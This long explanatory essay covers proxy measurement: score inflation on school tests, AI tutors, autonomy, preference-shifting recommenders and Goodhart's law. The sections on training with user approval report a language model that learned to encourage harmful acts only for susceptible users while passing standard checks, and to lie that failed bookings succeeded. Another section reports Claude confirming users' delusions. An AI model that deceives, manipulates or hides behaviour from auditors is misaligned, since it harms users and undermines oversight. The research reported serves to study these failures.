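In Kentucky, fourth graders' reading scores on the state's high-stakes test rose by 0.76 standard deviations between 1992 and 1994, while their scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) fell by 0.03. NAEP is a federal test that samples students in each state and has no consequences for their schools. Differences in content are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because Kentucky had based its test partly on NAEP's frameworks, according to *The Validity of Gains in Scores*. Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity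 with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*.

Texas had gains on its state test so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the state test with NAEP in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between black and white students shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception, because Texas improved faster than the country on NAEP, though still by less than on its own test.

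Klein and colleagues also gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three other tests, a few weeks after the state tests. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between schools' average scores on the state mathematics test and the other mathematics test was 0.02. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, but is unlikely to be near 0.7. The schools with the poorest students may have prepared hardest for the state test, which would have hidden the usual differences between rich and poor schools.

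Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that we should expect students to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum. This could explain part of the difference in Texas. But Koretz points out that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation, since even a well-matched test omits most of it. Texas also published its questions after each test and wrote very similar ones the next year.

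Recent gaps are much smaller. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min estimate that between 2009 and 2024, scores on state tests rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky's gap was about 16 times as large. Some of the recent gap may come from test content rather than inflation, but the gap could add up to 0.25 standard deviations on a test that stayed the same for ten years.

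### When pressure helped students

If the Texas gains had been only inflation, pressure to raise scores would not have helped students later in life. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed five cohorts of students who entered high school in the 1990s. To avoid a rating of "Low Performing", a school needed 25 percent of its tenth graders to pass each exam in 1995, and the requirement rose by 5 percentage points a year to 50 percent in 2000. The researchers compared students from cohorts in the same school that had different risks of missing the requirement.

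Students in cohorts at risk of the low rating scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to attend and finish a four-year college, and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. Almost all the benefit went to students who had entered high school with low scores. They also took more mathematics courses, including some beyond the level of the exam, so their schools did more than drill them on exam questions.

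But schools close to the higher rating of "Recognized" didn't raise scores, and their weakest students later had less education and lower earnings. Deming and colleagues present strong but indirect evidence that these schools classified weak students as needing special education, which exempted them from the test. A school just short of a higher rating could reach it by exempting only a few weak students. A school where most students were failing basic mathematics would have had trouble exempting enough of them to avoid a low rating, so it had a good reason to teach them. The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether the system benefited Texas students as a whole.

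Other evidence shows that test scores reflect something about teaching that matters in adult life. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school and tax records for about a million children. They measured each teacher's value added, the amount by which the teacher raises test scores after adjusting for the students' earlier scores and backgrounds. One year with a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure raised college attendance at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent, and earnings at 28 by 1.3 percent. These gains appeared even though the effect on test scores faded quickly in later grades.

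These results support using scores to identify good teachers. They don't show that the scores would remain as informative if teachers' jobs depended on them. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing the worst 5 percent of teachers would add $250,000 to the lifetime income of each classroom, but they give the same caveat.

Even narrow gains may be worth having. In the 1990s, Chicago began holding back students who failed a test. Scores on that test then rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, but the policy had little visible effect on a separate state test. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, Brian Jacob asks whether it is really of no interest that children got better at adding fractions. He is right that it matters, provided that they did learn to add them and didn't lose something more important in exchange.

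When schools are under pressure to raise test scores, the scores still reflect students' understanding if teaching the subject is the easiest way to raise them. This is more likely when the questions are hard to predict, the school can't choose who takes the test, and ordinary good teaching is enough to reach the target.

### AI tutors and unaided performance

A student practicing with a language model can get high marks without learning much, even if nobody rewards the marks. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested this in a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The experiment took place in fall 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students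 practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI, and then all took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results.

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
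| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | about the same |

The researchers think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The hints prevented most of the harm, but the gain in practice didn't carry over to the exam in either group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both groups were learning much faster than the students without AI.

The experiment was short and used a model that is now three years old. Newer models are much better at mathematics, which could make them better tutors but also makes it easier to copy a correct answer. Hints can help in other settings. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an online experiment with 274 people, in which those who received hints written by ChatGPT learned more than those who received none.

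Studies from 2026 don't settle how much a good tutoring system improves students' unaided work. In a pilot with pharmacy students, *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that active users of an AI tutor scored higher than non-users, but the difference could be due to chance. Students who used it for seven or more sessions also scored higher than those who used it once or twice, perhaps because keen students study more and use the tutor more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring program for disadvantaged students that didn't let the AI supply answers, and concludes that this approach can help students manage their own learning. That skill is useful, but measuring it doesn't replace an exam on the subject.

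### Audit tests, fresh questions and AI examiners

An audit test covers the same knowledge as the main test, but schools have no chance or no reason to prepare for it. If scores rise on the main test but not on the audit test, the gain is probably inflated. Klein and colleagues recommend giving such tests from time to time, and NAEP already works as one for whole states.

Audit tests are good at detecting large amounts of inflation but not small ones. By Lehr's rule, detecting a gap as large as Kentucky's would take only 26 students in each year, while detecting a gap of 0.05 standard deviations would take 6,400. A school may have only 60 students in a grade. NAEP usually tests about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject, and Reardon and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in its two-year state trends is error. They show that combining NAEP with state scores,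 after correcting for the state tests' usual bias, gives a more accurate estimate of progress.

The choice of who takes an audit test can also distort its results. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. But the share of students whom schools excluded because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9 to 8.9 percent, according to an analysis by Lauress Wise. If the additional excluded students would have scored 40 points below the average, including them would have cut the gain to about 3.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Wise estimated these students' NAEP scores from their state test scores, which a critic told Education Week (1999) was comparing "apples to oranges".

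New questions make coaching harder. Klein and colleagues suggested in 2000 that computers could draw each student's questions from banks of thousands, and language models can now write such questions cheaply. The new questions have to vary in content and format as well as wording, so replacing a band with cheerleaders in an old question isn't enough. They also have to be about as hard as last year's. Examiners usually check this by trying questions out on students beforehand, which risks leaking them.

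Koretz suggests putting audit questions inside the ordinary test. If students do well on familiar kinds of questions but badly on new ones about the same topics, the difference indicates how much their scores are inflated. This would give information about every school without a separate test, though each school's result would still be noisy. Koretz also recommends attainable targets, several measures and a role for professional judgment in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (2005). If a class stops doing experiments, for example, a head teacher who watches lessons may notice long before the effect shows up in audit test results.

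An oral examination by AI could go further, because the examiner can respond to what a student has just said. A student who has memorized that a right triangle has sides 3, 4 and 5 would have to explain what happens if the right angle becomes wider. Human examiners can do this too, but few schools can afford to give every student an hour with one. An AI examiner could also ask each student about different topics, which would make it harder for teachers to predict what they could leave out of their lessons.

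The technology still needs testing for this purpose. AI survey interviewers already mishear answers and ask uneven follow-up questions, and these problems would be much more serious in an exam that decides whether someone graduates. An examiner that favored fluent answers would reward confident students, and schools would soon teach their students to sound confident. Someone would also have to supervise the room, since a student with a hidden earpiece could get answers from another AI system. A good first test would compare the AI examiner's marks with those of expert human examiners, using students whose schools had been coaching them for the AI exam.

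### How much of the difficulty comes from rewards

When no rewards depend on the scores, a small sample of questions can measure knowledge quite well. Koretz, writing in Education Week (2008), compares a test to a political poll, which leaves out most voters but is still useful. A poll of 2,000 Colombians in June 2010 put one presidential candidate 32 points ahead, and he won by 42. If his campaign had known who those 2,000 people were and promised each of them a car, the poll would have been useless. Similarly, most problems with measuring understanding begin when people have a reason to target the questions on the test. The Turkish experiment shows that rewards aren't the only cause, because a chatbot raised students' practice scores without anyone trying to mislead a teacher.

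This difficulty is largely practical, because an observer who knew everything about a student's mind would know which problems the student could solve. But examiners also have to decide what belongs in the subject. In Chicago, students improved by 6.8 percentage points on computation questions and 4.3 on problem-solving questions. Whether that was a good use of their time depends partly on how much one values each skill.

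AI makes that choice harder. If people can nearly always ask a language model for help, some will think schools should test how well students work with one rather than what they can do alone. Others will reply that people can't check an AI system's work unless they understand the subject themselves. A hospital may want nurses who can spot a wrong dose without help, while a shop may not care whether its cashiers can add.

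## Autonomy when the system under evaluation shapes what people want

A cashier who can add without help may still let a language model decide whether to change jobs or what to text an ex-husband. Whether that is a loss depends on how it affects the cashier's autonomy, roughly the ability to run one's life by one's own values. User satisfaction is a poor indicator of autonomy because an AI system that changes what people want can earn better ratings without improving, as a restaurant can when its regulars get used to oversalted food.

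### Three accounts of autonomy

Suppose that for two years Nadia has let a chatbot choose her meals, weekend plans and replies to friends, and says she is glad to. Philosophers disagree about what would make this arrangement her own choice.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin considered whether people endorse their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also wish not to want it. On their view, Nadia's desire to consult the chatbot is her own if she approves of it on reflection. Frankfurt was writing about free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, but later writers adopted the idea as a model of autonomy. In 1988 Dworkin dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, and asked instead whether they are able to question if they do. A researcher applying the original view would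 have to find out what Nadia thinks of her desire after reflecting on it, whereas one applying Dworkin's later view would have to test whether she can question it at all.

The chatbot may also have shaped Nadia's approval, if it has spent two years telling her that wise people delegate. John Christman argues that a desire is a person's own if they would not reject it on learning how it was formed. To apply this test, the researcher would need a history of Nadia's desire and her reaction to an honest account of it. Chat logs could provide a better history than exists for most desires, but few users ever see such an account, so their reaction is usually counterfactual.

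Relational accounts, which Lee (2023) credits largely to feminist philosophers, consider a person's relationships with others. Some of them hold that Nadia lacks autonomy if her employer runs the chatbot and would fire her for ignoring it, even if she is happy to obey. The researcher would have to find out what else she could do and what would happen to her if she refused.

Nadia can count as autonomous on one of these accounts and not on another, even when nobody disputes the facts. The accounts also differ on whether her values must be good. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) contrasts theories that allow any values a person accepts on their own with theories that require the capacity to revise one's values in light of reasonable ones. If Nadia came to care about nothing except the chatbot's praise, only a theory that allows any values could count her as autonomous.

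### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this adjustment happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A survey would record the fox as satisfied without the grapes. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* summarizes Elster's objection that such preferences are not autonomous.

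Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum criticize satisfaction-based measures of wellbeing because people adapt their desires to their circumstances. Someone who has never had schooling or medical care may stop wanting them, so a satisfaction survey would understate what they lack. Sen and Nussbaum would instead measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* discusses the problem using a project on young people who had rejected higher education. One might dislike studying and another might have given up on university because it never seemed possible, but both could say in a survey that they were content.

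Discounting what people say they want can be paternalistic. Anyone who sets aside the second young person's answer needs another view of what is good for that person, and may then impose it. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter tests of which desires count could encourage policies that override people's actual desires. Adapting one's preferences can also be wise. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has not been fooled, and treating the new preference as a symptom would be insulting. Researchers can at least ask the young people what they would choose if money and grades were no obstacle, although those answers may also reflect adaptation.

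### How a system can raise its own score

Nobody hung the grapes out of reach to make the fox content without them. A company that optimizes user satisfaction has a reason to change what people want, and may do so without intending to:

1. The company judges its system by how satisfied users are.
2. Using the system changes what satisfies them.
3. Users rate the system by their new preferences, and its score rises.

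The score alone can't show whether the system got better at meeting people's existing preferences or their preferences shifted toward what it provided.

Suppose a reader rates long articles 6 out of 10 and celebrity gossip 4. App A recommends articles for two months, and the reader's tastes stay the same. App B recommends gossip for two months. After the first month of gossip, the reader finds articles tiring and rates them 2, and rates gossip 9.

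| Preferences used to score both months | App A (articles) | App B (gossip) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's preferences at the time | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 9 = 13 | B |
| The reader's preferences at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | A |
| The preferences that app B produces | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 + 9 = 18 | B |

App B gets higher monthly ratings, although the reader would have rejected it at the start. A survey at the end wouldn't resolve this conflict, because each app's readers would prefer the one they had used.

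More data on the reader's ratings would not show whether their earlier or later preferences should count, so this part of the difficulty is inherent. If app B had instead recommended poetry, which bored the reader in the first month and delighted them in the second, the ratings could be exactly the same, but many people would now trust the later preferences rather than the earlier ones.

### The problem in machine learning

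In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a similar reversal in a simulation where users drifted toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender only to maximize long-term engagement, and another to maximize engagement while also suiting users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed after seeing random recommendations.

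| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Trained for engagement only | Also penalized for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalized recommender was bound to do well in the last two rows, since the researchers had trained it on those measures. More strikingly, the other recommender scored higher by users' current preferences, but its recommendations had no value by their initial preferences. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so the figures don't show how often real recommenders manipulate users.

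Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem formally. Let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let *R*(*a*, θ) be how someone in that state rates the system's action *a*. If the person's state changes from θ₁ to θ₂ and so on, the total by their preferences at the time is

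*R*(*a*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₂) + *R*(*a*₃, θ₃) + ...,

while the total by their initial preferences is

*R*(*a*₁, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂, θ₁) + *R*(*a*₃, θ₁) + ....

In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this −100 at first, but the exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates it 100. The system's total score returns to zero at the second step and is positive from the third. After ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by Bob's preferences at each step, and −1,000 by his initial ones.

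Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other can't be undone. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best average the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Shortening the planning horizon isn't a reliable solution, because the system may then choose clickbait, which pleases people at first but disappoints them later.

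Scoring everything by initial preferences also has problems. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system arrived, the system would work to keep him believing in them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system designed to satisfy his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

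The 2024 paper compares eight possible goals for such a system and finds that each can lead to objectionable influence or excessive caution. Under the most cautious goal, a system may act only if the result is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. This protects Bob, but it would rule out the poetry app as well as the gossip app if the reader in the earlier example would otherwise have gone on reading articles.

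### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When the users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to give it, despite earlier safety training against it.

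The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training.

Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but not in others. In one setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead discouraged people from making the trip, which is harder to detect.

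Most of these results show a model exploiting what people already want. The case closest to changing their preferences involved users who were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking, and who gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and they tested no real users, but the experiment still shows why an average rating is a weak safeguard. Auditors would do better to read conversations. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 150 users has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, though the auditor would still have to recognize the manipulation.

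### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for threats to autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the language model Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

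To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for technical help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports the rates of severe cases.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
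| Value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

At the first rate, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software. Users usually sought this kind of help themselves, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should write.

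These rates are rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone's preferences over time.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as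 "it wasn't me".

No user rated the same conversation twice, so these ratings don't show that anyone had a change of heart. The researchers compared different conversations and used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify people who had acted against their values, so low ratings from this group are unsurprising. More revealingly, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if a system had changed the standard by which people judged it.

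The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the December sample, but caution that some may have occurred. People whose values had shifted without their noticing would have no reason to complain, so the method is least likely to detect the most complete changes.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer and which developers use to train assistants. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the model's highest-scoring responses barely changed how often such answers appeared. Users' ratings had suggested a stronger tendency toward disempowerment, but a training signal that doesn't favor responses that preserve autonomy still won't protect it.

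### Measures that don't rely on satisfaction alone

One alternative is to have people stop using a system for a while and then see what they choose. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. The 14-day group also spent more time with others in person, and some said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so they may not have expected it to affect their social lives.

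Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, not whether people still wanted the assistant. To test autonomy, researchers would also need to ask participants at the end of the break how much they wanted to use it from then on. This approach assumes that people's preferences after a break are more their own than their preferences before it. That is plausible for a gambling app, but less so for a hearing aid, whose owner might get used to silence and forget what conversation was like. A two-week break may also be too short to undo a change that took two years.

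Comparing users with people who have never used the system, ideally after assigning access at random, avoids the problem of incomplete recovery. Early experiments on AI's influence have mixed results. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed how people behaved when they had an incentive to choose carefully. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) notes that effects that build up over years are still unclear.

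Such a comparison can show that a system changed people, but calling the change a harm assumes that the preferences they would otherwise have had are the right standard. Advertisers, parents and other apps shaped those preferences too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that a system held to this standard could never help people improve on the preferences they would have developed without it. Unexposed people are also becoming harder to find, and even someone who has never used a chatbot may have friends who take advice from one.

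Researchers could instead ask people whether, looking back, they endorse what the system did to them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a formal version, in which a course of events is acceptable only if the person's final preferences support it. Frankfurt and Dworkin's early view suggests a similar test. But this kind of test relies on preferences the system has already shaped, so App B's reader would endorse two months of gossip, and Bob would be grateful for the conspiracy theories.

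A better version would follow Christman by telling people how they had changed before asking whether they approved. App B could show its reader that gossip had grown from a tenth of their reading to nine tenths, and that the app had promoted it because it kept them scrolling. An objection from the reader would then be good evidence against the app, but approval would be weaker evidence for it, because the app may have shaped the taste they used to judge it. The company could also ask new users what changes they would welcome, which would take their earlier preferences into account but might rule out discoveries like the poetry.

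Testing the AI system's behavior avoids the need to find out what users want. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 language models 3,000 simulated requests and used another model to grade the answers on six kinds of behavior that support human agency, such as asking clarifying questions and correcting misinformation. Average scores for these behaviors ranged from 24 to 42 percent. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' unusual values. Many of the models are now out of date, but the method works on newer ones.

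The tests rest on a judgment about whose preferences count. In one, a user cares intensely about something odd, such as palindromes, and the model loses points for steering them toward money instead. In another, a stressed user asks the model to make an important life decision, and the model loses points for making it. To score well, the model must respect the user's stated values in the first test but not carry out the user's stated request in the second. This view of autonomy is reasonable, but someone who had thought carefully about delegating the decision could call it paternalistic.

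Human judges don't provide a clear standard either. When 468 people graded some of the answers, a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's agreement with the human average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the results as a score to maximize. A model trained to do so might ask a clarifying question before every answer, even when the user had already said exactly what they wanted.

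## How far optimization drifts from a badly measured good

A developer who rewards a model for asking clarifying questions will get more of them and less of whatever the reward leaves out. Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces. In the model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), rewarding workers for one task draws effort away from the tasks that the employer doesn't measure.

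### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a caseworker at a welfare office splits ten hours between processing applications, which the office counts, and helping applicants with their problems, which it doesn't. If the caseworker spends *m* hours on the measured task and *u* hours on the unmeasured one, let the value of the work be √*m* + √*u*, so the first hour on either task is worth more than the tenth. The caseworker chooses the split that earns the largest reward.

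| What the office rewards | Hours on *m* | Hours on *u* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks at their full worth | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Only *m* | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| *m* at its full worth, *u* at half | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |

Ignoring *u* loses 1.31 compared with the even split. Rewarding it at half its worth recovers 1.08 of that loss, or over four fifths. Even a crude measure of a neglected good can therefore be very useful.

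However, this assumes that *u* declines smoothly. Suppose applicants open up only to someone who has time for them, so that less than 3 hours of help achieves nothing. A split of 8 and 2 then wastes the 2 hours and produces √8, or 2.83, which is worse than ignoring *u* altogether. As with other tipping points, much depends on whether the measure reflects the sudden loss. If the reward for *u* also fell to zero below 3 hours, the caseworker would choose 7 and 3, for a value of 4.38. If the office rewards time spent helping whether or not it helps anyone, the caseworker will stay at 8 and 2.

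Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. If an office pays staff a bonus for processing applications, they might give less help, and that loss could outweigh the gain in speed. But a fixed wage relies on people doing some of each task without a reward for either, and a program that only searches for higher scores has no tendency to do that.

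### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. A robot changes the world to raise a score that depends on only some of those attributes. If the robot reaches the highest possible score, every attribute outside the score will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score further.

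Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix is 5 points of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement quality. The system will end with about 7.1 points of each of those two and zero of the others, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

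The loss in these examples is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions:

- At least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. Hours of help stop at zero, but relations between neighbors can go from warm to indifferent to violent.
- For any level of value, the affordable states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level. Diminishing returns to every attribute are usually enough to ensure this.

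In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions miss the point. Compactness excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, though a proxy can clearly still do harm there. The theorem also describes what happens if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some neglected feature is now above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Fully optimizing the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are now.

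The condition holds for a caseworker who already splits the day evenly, since dropping *u* would lower the day's value from 4.47 to at most 3.16. It fails for one who spends an hour on each task and does nothing for the other eight, because that day is worth only 2 and rewarding *m* alone would improve it. A measure that omits half of what matters can therefore improve a failing institution and still damage a good one. This may help explain why pressure to raise test scores benefited weak students in Texas high schools that risked the lowest rating, but not in schools close to a higher one.

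Neth's condition is easier to accept than compactness because it requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a numerical scale of value. But it doesn't show how soon the damage will begin. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and that predicting the short run would take stronger assumptions about how the optimizer works.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These models cover only measures that omit part of the good. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal.

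| Form | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores also contain the luckiest errors | The year's top fund manager usually does less well the next year |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie outside the range where the measure worked | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
| Causal | Acting on the measure, or on something linked to it, changes its relationship to the goal | So many windmills go up on a windy site that they slow the wind |
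| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | In a story that may be untrue, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

One proxy can fail in several of these ways. The Center for AI Safety reports in a newsletter that Lincoln Electric once paid typists by the keystroke, and that typists apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing the same key. The failure was adversarial because the typists wanted money rather than finished letters, and causal because pressing the key raised the count without producing any text. Score inflation in schools often combines these two kinds of failure.

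### Random noise and rare large errors

Diffuseness mainly adds noise, which causes regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this form of failure, but it is also the mildest. Suppose a government chooses among many possible policies whose true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It measures each effect with random error that has the same standard deviation, and adopts the policy with the highest score. On average, that policy's true effect is half its score.

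Now suppose that one measurement in 1,000 also contains a huge error, such as a typing mistake, that adds from 100 to 10,000 points to the score. If any policies have such errors, the one with the largest error will almost always get the highest score, although its true effect is 0 on average.

| Policies compared | True effect of the winner, with no errors | With ordinary noise | With noise and rare huge errors |
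|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Ordinary noise in a measure loses nearly 30 percent of the possible gain, but comparing more policies still finds better ones. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, a wide search mostly selects policies whose scores are inflated by error. A government comparing ten policies would hardly notice the difference, but an AI system comparing 10,000 would do no better than choosing at random. A loophole in a measure works like one of these rare errors, except that an optimizer may also learn where to find more loopholes.

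Leaving a good out of a measure does harm even when every number in the measure is exact. Once the caseworker reaches the even split, each further hour spent on applications lowers the total value, and better data on applications wouldn't change that.

### How delay, missing comparisons and disputed values add to drift

Delay determines how far a measure can drift before anyone finds out. If the drift grows steadily, its size by then is the yearly rate times the delay. Suppose a school system adapts its teaching to its tests a little more each year, and each year's change costs the pupils another 0.5 percent of their adult earnings. If the earnings records take 20 years to arrive, the loss will reach 10 percent before anyone sees evidence of it. If AI tools let schools adapt twice as fast, the loss will reach 20 percent.

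As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the score repeatedly. People start with the attributes that matter most at the moment and choose new ones at regular intervals. Each score is reliable only near the state of the world it was designed for, so here too the speed of change times the interval between corrections has to stay small. The remedy also assumes that the robot lowers a neglected attribute only when this helps its score. Neth objects that to choose the right attributes, people would have to measure all of them and how much each one matters, and then they would hardly need a proxy.

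Neth also considers the simpler rule of stopping optimization when things get worse. People who follow it need to know only whether life is improving, but when effects are delayed, they may not be able to tell even that.

Counterfactuality causes a different mistake, because life can improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the product or policy being judged. Suppose a growing economy raises trust by 3 points a year while a popular app lowers it by 1. People see only the 2-point rise, so they have no reason to stop the app. In a recession, they might scrap a program that was helping because trust fell anyway. Misplaced credit also leads to causal failures. If a city credits new streetlights with a fall in crime that came from a better job market, it will buy more streetlights, which won't reduce crime.

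People may leave a contested good out of a measure on purpose. Suppose a wellbeing index omits quiet Sundays because only a minority cares about them. An optimizer will then sacrifice quiet whenever doing so raises the score, as it would anything else the index omits. Neth compares the features of the world to people bargaining over a fixed budget, and the proxy to a deal that suits only some of them.

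This omission is harder to correct than a missing statistic, because the people who chose the index may think nothing is missing. All three models assume one true goal, so they can't determine whose goal it should be.

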